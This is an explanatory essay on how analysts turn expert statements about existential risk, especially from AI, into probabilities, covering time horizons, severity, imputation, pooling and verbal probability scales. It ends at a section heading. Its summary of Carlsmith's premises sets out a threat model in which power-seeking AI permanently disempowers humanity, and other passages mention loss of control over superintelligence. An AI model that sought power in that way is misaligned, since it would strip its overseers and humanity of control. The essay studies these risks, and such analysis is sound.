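# Turning expert statements into probabilities of existential catastrophe

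## What these estimates claim and where they come from

An estimate of existential risk is a probability that humanity will die out or suffer some other disaster from which it can never recover. Researchers have estimated this probability for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). A few of the estimates come from counts of past events. Those for new technologies come mostly from the opinions of experts, many of whom use only words and never give a number.

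On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and news outlets repeated Hubinger's figure within a day.

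The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed Hubinger's ">10%" to "10%". Hubinger had given only a lower bound, which is consistent with a belief of 11% or 60%. The headline also omits his view, reported in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, that the risk from current models is low and the danger lies in AI that improves itself. He did not explain how AI would kill everyone, as GDN Online pointed out. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years" but gave no probability. To compare his statement with Hubinger's, an analyst has to supply the missing number. This is an example of *imputation*, which means assigning a number to a statement whose author gave none or gave only a bound.

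### A degree of belief

Probability has two common meanings. In the frequentist sense, it describes how often something happens. Volcanologists, for example, count large eruptions in the geological record and divide by the number of years it covers. In the Bayesian sense, it is a *subjective probability*, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes that an event will happen. Hubinger's one-in-ten figure can only be subjective, because there is no set of past worlds in which to count how often AI killed everyone.

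In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers put numbers on existential risk, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) hold that anyone who states a subjective probability must give reasons for it, so that others can challenge or update it. People debating AI risk rarely do this in any detail. They use the informal term *P(doom)* for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a field with no standard way of calculating it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has put his own figure at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The highest figure Scribner gives is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher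 Roman Yampolskiy. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

*Odds* express the same belief on another scale. They are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 and 10% is odds of 0.11. (Journalists often use the word loosely to mean probability, as when Axios wrote that Hubinger put the odds of extinction at over 10%.) Odds are convenient because they turn Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief on new evidence, into a multiplication. Suppose someone at 10% learns of an event that is twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. The odds double from 0.11 to 0.22, and the probability rises to 18%.

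### Which event, and by when

Early in his work on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were often too vague to be held to account. He responded, as *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts, by demanding an objective measure and a deadline. Hubinger's sentence has both. The deadline sets the *horizon*, the date or period to which a probability applies. Similar probabilities can imply very different levels of risk if their horizons differ. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI alone, estimates that *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) discusses. Ord's figure for AI and Hubinger's are both about 10%, but Hubinger's covers a decade rather than a century. If risk were constant, 10% per decade would compound to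 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over a century, while 10% per century would be about 1% per decade. Risk need not be constant, however. Someone who thinks the danger lies in a single transition to AI far more able than any human will assign most of the risk to a few years.

Estimates also differ in the event they describe. Extinction means that every human dies. *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and also a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery. A *global catastrophe* is a lesser event with a stated threshold, such as the death of at least 10% of people within five years. The threshold varies between papers. *No Place to Hide?* gives the most common meaning as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months to years, while *Climate Endgame* requires a loss of 25% and severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

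Public statements do not keep these events distinct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could mean almost anything. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people lose control of superintelligence "then most people could die". His statement is conditional and concerns most people, whereas Hubinger wrote of all people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI. Nolan called the second figure close to Hubinger's. The numbers are close, but the researchers were judging a wider event. The 2023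 version of the general question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes, counts "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" alongside extinction and sets no date. Nathan Lambert, who thinks complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, complained in the newsletter Interconnects that people who talk about existential risks mean very different things, but he credited Hubinger with at least being clear.

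An estimate that sets a lower threshold for catastrophe can give the same probability for a far smaller event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By comparison, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people.

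The general rule is that a probability can only fall, or stay level, as the severity threshold rises, because every event that kills half of humanity also kills a tenth of it. Beard and colleagues define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and their review deals only with the first factor. They warn that some of the studies they cover fix the severity at extinction, others at civilisational collapse, and others nowhere. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, took up the relation between the two factors in a published reply. For a hazard that does its damage through mass death, the relation has a simple form:

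P(existential catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × P(existential catastrophe, given global catastrophe)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity this century at 5%, and thinks one in fifty such wars would end in permanent collapse. The existential risk from such a war is then 0.1%. A colleague who accepts the 5% but thinks half of such wars would end in permanent collapse gets 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. Much of the disagreement about familiar hazards is over how likely a catastrophe is to end in permanent collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war and pandemics could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to wipe out the species on their own.

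The formula fits AI less well. People could permanently lose control of their future with few deaths, so the probability of existential catastrophe may exceed that of any mass killing. Whether such a loss counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on what someone values, because "prospects" means prospects worth having. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) acknowledge that the term "existential catastrophe" can be used as a description or as a value judgement.

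### Why past cases cannot settle the matter

Based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 87,000 per decade. Baum cautions, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, that the estimate leaves out how fragile modern civilisation is. The bound also doesn't apply to engineered viruses or advanced AI, which earlier humans never faced.

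A short record can mislead even for a hazard that has occurred before. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 per year. The chance of seeing no strike in a century is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%, and in that case a simple count would put the risk at zero. Data on near misses can partly make up for a short record. For the worst events, the record is also biased, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Observers therefore always find a past without one, an effect called the "anthropic shadow". Estimates also depend on the analyst's judgement, even when data are available. Two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza sets off a pandemic used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

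Waiting until the deadline does little to show which extinction forecast was better, because nobody would be left to compare them if extinction happened, and survival may barely distinguish them. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity survives to 2036, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%. The ratio between these is only 1.1, so an observer who began by trusting both people equally should now put 52% of their trust in the second.

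Smaller losses can be observed, so Tetlock and others have built the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of the largest of these disasters below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A run of accurate forecasts about thousand-death disasters would be some evidence for trusting its forecasts of larger ones, but only if small and large disasters have similar causes.

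### What the published estimates rest on

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the 66 sources counted in their text, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI, one of which was a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure through the ways it could happen and gives each branch a probability. Its structure is explicit, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

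They also graded each method on a scale from Very Low to High. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is, accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is its value for policy and communication. The grades for the methods that draw on opinion were these, with an asterisk where the reviewers were less confident:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
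|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Survey, answers averaged | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted average of opinions | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Hubinger's post belongs in the first row. Beard and colleagues mark such opinions down because people are routinely overconfident, which is more dangerous when their names are attached to a figure. They add that a few hours of training make most people fairly good at judging their own uncertainty, yet few people who publish these estimates mention any training. Averaging a survey cancels individual errors only if the respondents judge independently, which is hard to ensure in a close-knit field. Weighting people by their track record is not possible because nobody has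 a record of predicting extinction. Enhanced solicitation, which does best, includes training beforehand and structured discussion between rounds of answers. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on an outcome, cannot pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

The grades are informal and are themselves expert opinion. The review is also dated. In 2020 Beard and colleagues wrote that no *superforecasters*, people with top accuracy records in earlier tournaments on short-range questions, had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction, but superforecasters have since done so. It is harder to dismiss the reviewers' complaint that researchers keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist.

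### Three routes from opinion to number

An analyst can get these probabilities in three ways. The first is to have a *coder*, either a person or a language model, read what an expert has written and impute a probability to it. The second is *elicitation*, which means asking people for probabilities under a set procedure. The third is a *persuasion tournament*, a contest that rewards participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improve other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people worked on 59 questions. Half were superforecasters and half were subject experts, and the two groups disagreed substantially at the end. All three methods produce many answers, which the analyst can combine into one figure by *pooling*.

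Tournaments usually score forecasters with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 on that question if it does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

On a question about extinction, forecasters could only ever receive the first of those two scores, because no one would be alive to receive the second. The best score would go to anyone who had answered 0%. When an event cannot be scored, organisers can instead use *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

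## Assigning numbers to written statements

Coding uses what experts have already written or said in public, so it can include people who never answer surveys. But the coder has to make choices that the experts never made, and a careless coder can change the event, the date or the number without noticing.

### From a sentence to an interval

The coder should fix the event and the time horizon, for example human extinction by the end of 2100, before reading any statements. Otherwise, the coder may be tempted to define the event as whatever the most quotable people talked about.

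The coder also needs a rule for whose statements count. It should be one that another person could apply, such as "everyone who has published research on AI safety since 2020" rather than "leading experts." Many people have also given more than one figure. Hinton usually gives 10% to 20%, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists him at 50%. Ord's one in six allows for people responding to the danger, and he has said the figure would be about one in three if they carried on as they are. The coder can use the latest statement or the most fully argued one, but should choose the rule before looking at the figures.

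The coder then classifies each statement as an explicit number, a bound, a comparison, a conditional claim or words only. Explicit numbers need the least work. Comparisons also need a figure for the risk being compared against. Martin Rees, an astronomer who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave both in his lecture *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014). He said that the yearly risk of thermonuclear destruction during the Cold War was about 10,000 times the risk from asteroid impact, and that an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe arrives about once in ten million years. Multiplying the two gives a nuclear risk of one in a thousand per year, or about 4% over forty years. In the same lecture, however, he likened the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets, which would be 17% to 33%. The coder should record both readings.

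A conditional claim gives the probability of one event if another happens. Mark Lynas, who writes about climate change, once guessed that the chance of a full-scale collapse of society was 10% at two degrees of warming, 30% to 40% at three and 60% at four. To get an overall risk from these, the coder needs a probability for each level of warming, which Lynas did not supply. Christiano, quoted by Axios, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds one "without more robust alignment", but his statement does not say how likely people are to build one that way. If the coder reads "I expect" as at least 50%, the risk of losing control is at least 10% if there is a 20% chance that people build such a system, and at least 40% if there is an 80% chance.

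The coder first writes down the whole range that a statement allows. For Hubinger's ">10%", the range runs from 10% to 100%. If the analysis needs a single number, the coder picks one and marks it as the coder's own choice. The bound itself gives 10%, the geometric mean of 10% and 100% (the square root of their product) gives 32%, and the midpoint gives 55%. Hubinger's statement gives no reason to prefer any of the three. Some bounds carry no information. For example, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at ">0%" in a table of prominent people's figures.

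The coder then converts the interval to the common event and time horizon. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that analysts must account for severity when they estimate probability. Here, that means checking whether one event includes the other. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so a 20% probability of existential catastrophe means the probability of extinction is at most 20%, and a 20% probability of extinction means the probability of existential catastrophe is at least 20%. To narrow the interval further, the coder has to assume what share of existential catastrophes would be extinctions, and should record that assumption separately.

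The last step is to keep the quotation, with its date and source, beside the number. A second coder can then repeat the work, and anyone who doubts a figure can see where it came from.

### Aird's database and its import

In April 2020 Michael Aird, a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, published a spreadsheet of every numerical estimate of existential risk he could find. In his announcement, *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), he guessed that most of his readers had seen figures from a single informal 2008 survey of catastrophic-risk researchers. The survey had 13 participants, according to the appendix by Beard and colleagues, and Aird believed it had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's estimates to play the same role for another dozen years. He feared that people who saw so few numbers would anchor on them and then repeat one another,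 and he hoped that a large collection would "throw anchors in many directions" and so weaken each one.

The spreadsheet follows several of the rules above. Aird converted every estimate to a percentage and kept the original form in brackets. He grouped the estimates by broad type of event, and warned that those within a group may differ in their time horizons or in whether they concern extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly. He last updated the spreadsheet on 1 May 2023.

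Aird also declined to invent numbers. A reader suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler, who had told the writer William Poundstone, "I now think we humans will be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation but left the estimate column blank. He wrote that the quotation could mean a probability above 50%, but that people who say something will happen may only mean that it deserves more attention. He was also unsure whether Tipler meant extinction or the end of civilisation. To turn such a statement into a probability, an analyst needs evidence of what people mean by phrases like "I think it will happen".

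Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many platforms, later imported the database. Its format allows only one probability per answer, so the import replaced bounds and ranges with single numbers. Rees wrote that the odds of present civilisation surviving the century were no better than fifty-fifty, and the import recorded this as 0.5. The entry's title still refers to the survival of civilisation, so the figure is not a 50% risk of extinction, and the text beside it keeps Aird's "≤50%". "Yes" in this entry means that civilisation survives, whereas in most of the others it means that a disaster happens. At exactly 50% this makes no difference to the figure, but anyone who averaged the "yes" column would be mixing the probability of a good outcome with the probabilities of disasters.

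Other entries contain plain mistakes. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1% to 1%. The import entered 5.5%, ten times the midpoint of his range. Jaan Tallinn, another co-founder of the Cambridge centre, had given 33% to 50%. His entry is a probability of 41.5 (4,150%), which leaves −40.5 for "no". Christiano's 10% became 1%. The 10% was his estimate of how much the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future, not a probability of catastrophe. A 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would both fit it. These mistakes are easy to find because the import kept Aird's text beside each number.

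### Rees, Carlsmith and Hubinger

The sentence by Rees comes from his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes Rees as giving present civilisation odds of "no better than 50-50" of lasting until 2100. This implies a chance of 50% or more that it will not last until then, but gives no probability for human extinction.

Restatements of Rees's estimate changed the event almost at once. The book's subtitle was *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and the blurb on QBD Books' *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* gives "our species" only a 50/50 chance. The standfirst of Wakefield (2004), *Doom and Gloom by 2100*, kept civilisation as the event but dropped the bound, and said that Rees "calculates" the figure. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, stated both the event and the bound correctly.

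In a later interview with the magazine Vision, Rees denied predicting the end of the world and gave a 50% chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thus dropped the bound and named a somewhat different event. In the 2014 lecture he said of the book, "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out", though he had thought humanity would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. Three years later Hulme, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked him for the basis of the 50-50 calculation. Rees answered that nobody can really calculate it, but that he saw "at least a 50 percent risk" of a very severe setback to civilisation by 2100. A coder who takes the latest statement and a coder who takes the book both record 50% or more, but for different events, because civilisation could survive a very severe setback.

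Repeating an estimate years later with the same end date can also imply a higher yearly risk. When a writer for Gizmodo asked Rees nearly ten years after the book whether he had revised his odds, he said they were "about the same", although less of the century remained. If the risk is the same every year, 50% over the 97 years from 2003 is 0.71% per year, while 50% over the 83 years from 2017 is 0.83%. Rees probably did not intend to raise his yearly estimate by a sixth, and a coder should not treat such a round number as if he had.

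*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a coder far more information. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assigns a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
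2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

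The product of the premises' probabilities is 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%. A coder can use the separate figures to answer other questions without guessing. Leaving out the sixth premise, a value judgement, gives 5.4% for disempowerment alone. Leaving out the first gives 7.9% for catastrophe if such systems become feasible by 2070.

Carlsmith treats his 5% estimate as something of a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias the result downwards, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. He checked for this with a three-premise version, which also gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He admits this is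 a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to ">10%" without publishing new values for the premises. A coder who uses the latest statement therefore records a higher number with less information about how it was reached. The interval is 10% to 100%, the horizon is 2070, and the event is an existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI systems. This definition does not require anyone to die, and it excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

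Hubinger's statement has a clear bound and horizon, but the verb "could" is ambiguous. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it is >10%", which most naturally means a probability above 10% that AI will do so. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) joins the two phrases, so the figure reads as the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. That would be a weaker claim, because AI might become able to do so and never do it.

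Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. The error probably came from the Coxon post that Hubinger was replying to, which Axios quotes as using the phrase "the end of the decade".

### Changing the horizon

The effect of a wrong date depends on how the risk is spread over time. Growiec and Prettner write m(t) for the hazard, the risk of extinction at time t among worlds where humanity has survived so far. The probability of surviving until time t is then M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds). If the hazard is constant, this becomes M(t) = exp(−mt). A horizon that is twice as long therefore squares the probability of survival, and in general M(T) = M(t)^(T/t). Since the probability of extinction is one minus the probability of survival,

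p(T) = 1 − (1 − p(t))^(T/t)

Here p(t) is the probability over the stated horizon and p(T) is the probability over the new one. A 10% risk in a decade, extended over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, becomes 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%. Under the same formula, Hubinger's 10% over a decade becomes 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by that date would compound to about 22% over the decade, so Shendruk's restatement implies roughly twice the risk that Hubinger stated.

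Extending a 10% probability by 2036 to 54% by 2100 assumes a constant hazard. If all the danger falls in the first decade, the probability by 2100 is still 10%. If the hazard halves every ten years, it is 19%. If the hazard rises with time, it could exceed 54%. A constant hazard is hard to defend in Hubinger's case because he thinks the danger lies in self-improving AI.

Some conclusions need no assumption about how the hazard changes over time. The probability of extinction by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2036, so a lower bound for 2036 also holds for 2100, and an upper bound for 2100 also holds for 2036. Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI over a century is therefore consistent with anything from 0% to 10% over the first decade.

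These rules give the following intervals for two target events, without any assumption about the hazard. The intervals for Rees also take into account his 2014 remark.

| Statement | Event and horizon | Interval as stated | Extinction by 2100 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, "no better than 50-50" | Present civilisation does not survive, 2100 | 50% or more | Below 50% | No information |
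| Carlsmith, ">10%" | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, 2070 | Above 10% | No information | Above 10% |
| Hubinger, ">10%" | AI kills all humans, 2036 | Above 10% | Above 10% | Above 10% |
| Tipler, "wiped out this century" | Probably extinction, 2100 | None | Blank | Blank |

Only Hubinger's statement sets a lower bound on the chance of extinction. An analyst who also entered 50% for Rees and 10% for Carlsmith as lower bounds on extinction would be attributing to them estimates that neither gave.

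### Components that nobody stated

Growiec and Prettner took imputation a step further. They are economists who wanted to know how much risk from AI a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and for this they split P(doom) into four parts. The first, p₁, is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives in the period. The others are conditional: p₂ is the probability that such AI takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing, and p₄ that an AI with good goals at the start cannot correct them when they later go wrong. Disaster can follow from bad goals at the outset or from good goals that go wrong, so

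P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner took experts' overall figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and chose the four probabilities to roughly reproduce them. No one had asked the experts for these four numbers. Growiec and Prettner call them "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives" and say readers should not attribute them to the people named. For Hinton's 50%, they chose 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 48%. For Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, they chose 0.5 for all four, which gives 19% against a listed figure of 20%.

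A single P(doom) estimate cannot determine four separate probabilities. Growiec and Prettner's values for Amodei are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which come to 20%, almost the same as Bengio's total. But with the values for Amodei, such an AI is certain to arrive and will probably not take over, while with those for Bengio, it has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of taking over. Someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing takeovers or on improving an AI's goals would draw different conclusions from the two sets of values. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that scenarios with the same P(doom) can differ in growth and welfare, and they do not use the table to predict anything. Later papers may copy the values without this warning. More can be inferred from the values Carlsmith gives his premises, because he chose them himself and gave his reasons.

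The paper also attaches an estimate to the wrong event, as happened with Rees. It gives Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but his figure is for existential catastrophe over the coming century. His definition of existential catastrophe, which the paper cites in a footnote, includes outcomes that people survive.

### Whose numbers get into the data

Analysts who collect public statements mostly find people whom journalists quote. Shendruk's table lists Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, and Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are known for warning about AI. Four of the five also appear in Growiec and Prettner's table, which has nine rows. Neither table includes researchers who have thought about the question for years but never given an interview.

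People who think the risk is negligible rarely put a number on it. Lambert, for example, considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss. Aird said of his own database that the people who publish estimates tend to be those most worried about existential risk, and so are arguably more pessimistic than average. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to about AI are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he is too. This selection can greatly raise the average estimate. Suppose that four experts in ten put the risk at 20% and say so, while the other six put it at 0.1% and say nothing. The coder would find an average of 20%, but the average across all ten is about 8%. If the coder applies the rules for whose statements count and lists the experts before looking for numbers, the six who gave none will at least be recorded as missing.

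Authors also borrow from one another, and according to the database's front sheet, many estimators had probably seen each other's figures. Ord reached his 10% for AI by combining a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity appears this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He defended the 50% partly by pointing out that a typical AI expert would give the same answer. An analyst who counts Ord and a survey of AI experts as two independent sources is therefore counting some of the same opinion twice. Repeating a figure does not add evidence either, so the many articles that cite Hinton's 10% to 20% still represent one man's view.

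When a coder records a bound as a single number, the direction of the error depends on the speaker's view. Worried people tend to give lower bounds, such as Hendrycks's ">80%", and entering 80% understates his estimate. Confident sceptics tend to give upper bounds, such as the "<0.01%" that Growiec and Prettner list for Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and entering 0.01% overstates his. Keeping the intervals shows how large the error can be. The average of the five estimates in Shendruk's table would be 39% using the bottom of each range and 71% using the top, if all five people meant the same event, which is doubtful.

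## What probability words mean as numbers

Aird left Tipler's entry blank because he had no evidence of what people mean by "I think it will happen". Researchers have gathered such evidence since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to put a percentage on a word. People largely agree about "probably" but disagree about "could", the word that Hubinger, Marks and Christiano all used.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

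In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

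Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that gave probability ranges for five phrases: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They kept "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. Writers were not to add an adjective to it, as in "serious possibility". Kent thought writers liked that phrase because it suggests odds without making anyone responsible for them.

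Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and others said it gave language a false precision. Kent never got it printed in the estimates. His article asks analysts to keep using words, but to choose them from the five bands. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a retelling by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, who instead write that Kent saw numbers as the solution.

David Wark tested the vocabulary in a survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's article. He asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what chances out of 100, in steps of ten, each of 41 expressions conveyed. He counted a consensus when 70% of them answered within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of analysts close to 75. There was no consensus on "possibly", for which most answers fell between 10 and 80, or on "serious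 possibility", for which most fell between 25 and 95.

The most common answer for "possibly" was 50, partly because Wark recorded the midpoint when someone marked a range. He points out that he would have recorded 50 for a person who followed Kent's rule and marked 10 to 90. A coder who enters 50% for "possible" may therefore be assigning an even chance to a statement that meant "no idea".

### Averages and the people behind them

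Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which different people understood in distinctly different ways. Some put it near zero and others near 50, according to Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*

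The average number people attach to a probability word can be stable even though individuals differ. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that one person may consistently use "likely" for at least a 50% chance and another for at least 75%. Some of the studies it covers found that a single person's usage also shifts with context.

Words are also vague for each individual. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) represented this vagueness with a *membership function*, which gives every probability a score from 0 (the word does not fit it at all) to 1 (the word fits it perfectly). They estimated the functions in two experiments by having people compare probabilities in pairs. A simpler method asks each person for the lowest probability L that the word could describe, the best-fitting one B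 and the highest one U, and joins the three with straight lines:

membership(p) = (p − L) / (B − L) for p between L and B, and (U − p) / (U − B) for p between B and U

Suppose someone says that "possible" starts at 5%, fits best at 30% and stops at 70%. Its membership is then 0.2 at a probability of 10%, and 0.5 at 50%. These scores measure only how well the word fits a probability. The chance that a speaker who used the word had that probability in mind also depends on what speakers believe in the first place.

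### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for likelihood:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
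| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Many of the bands overlap, so "unlikely" sets only an upper limit of 33% and is consistent with one in a million.

A separate scale for confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The IPCC tells them not to treat the level as a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%. Hinton's view of AI shows why two scales are useful. He puts the likelihood at 10% to 20%, but his confidence is very low, since he calls any such number a wild guess.

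Laypeople read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por studied American readers in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. Budescu, Por and colleagues followed up with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. One sentence called more frequent heat waves "very likely", which the IPCC defines as over 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University's account of the study. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, doubling the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the guidelines define them.

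*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of showing readers the numbers behind probability words. The study gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence community's scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Neither a table that readers could click to open nor a pop-up note made a substantial difference.

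These studies tested readers of documents that follow a published scale. An AI researcher posting on X does not follow one, so a coder who applies the IPCC's bands to the post assumes that the researcher would have agreed to them.

### Why one table cannot serve extinction claims

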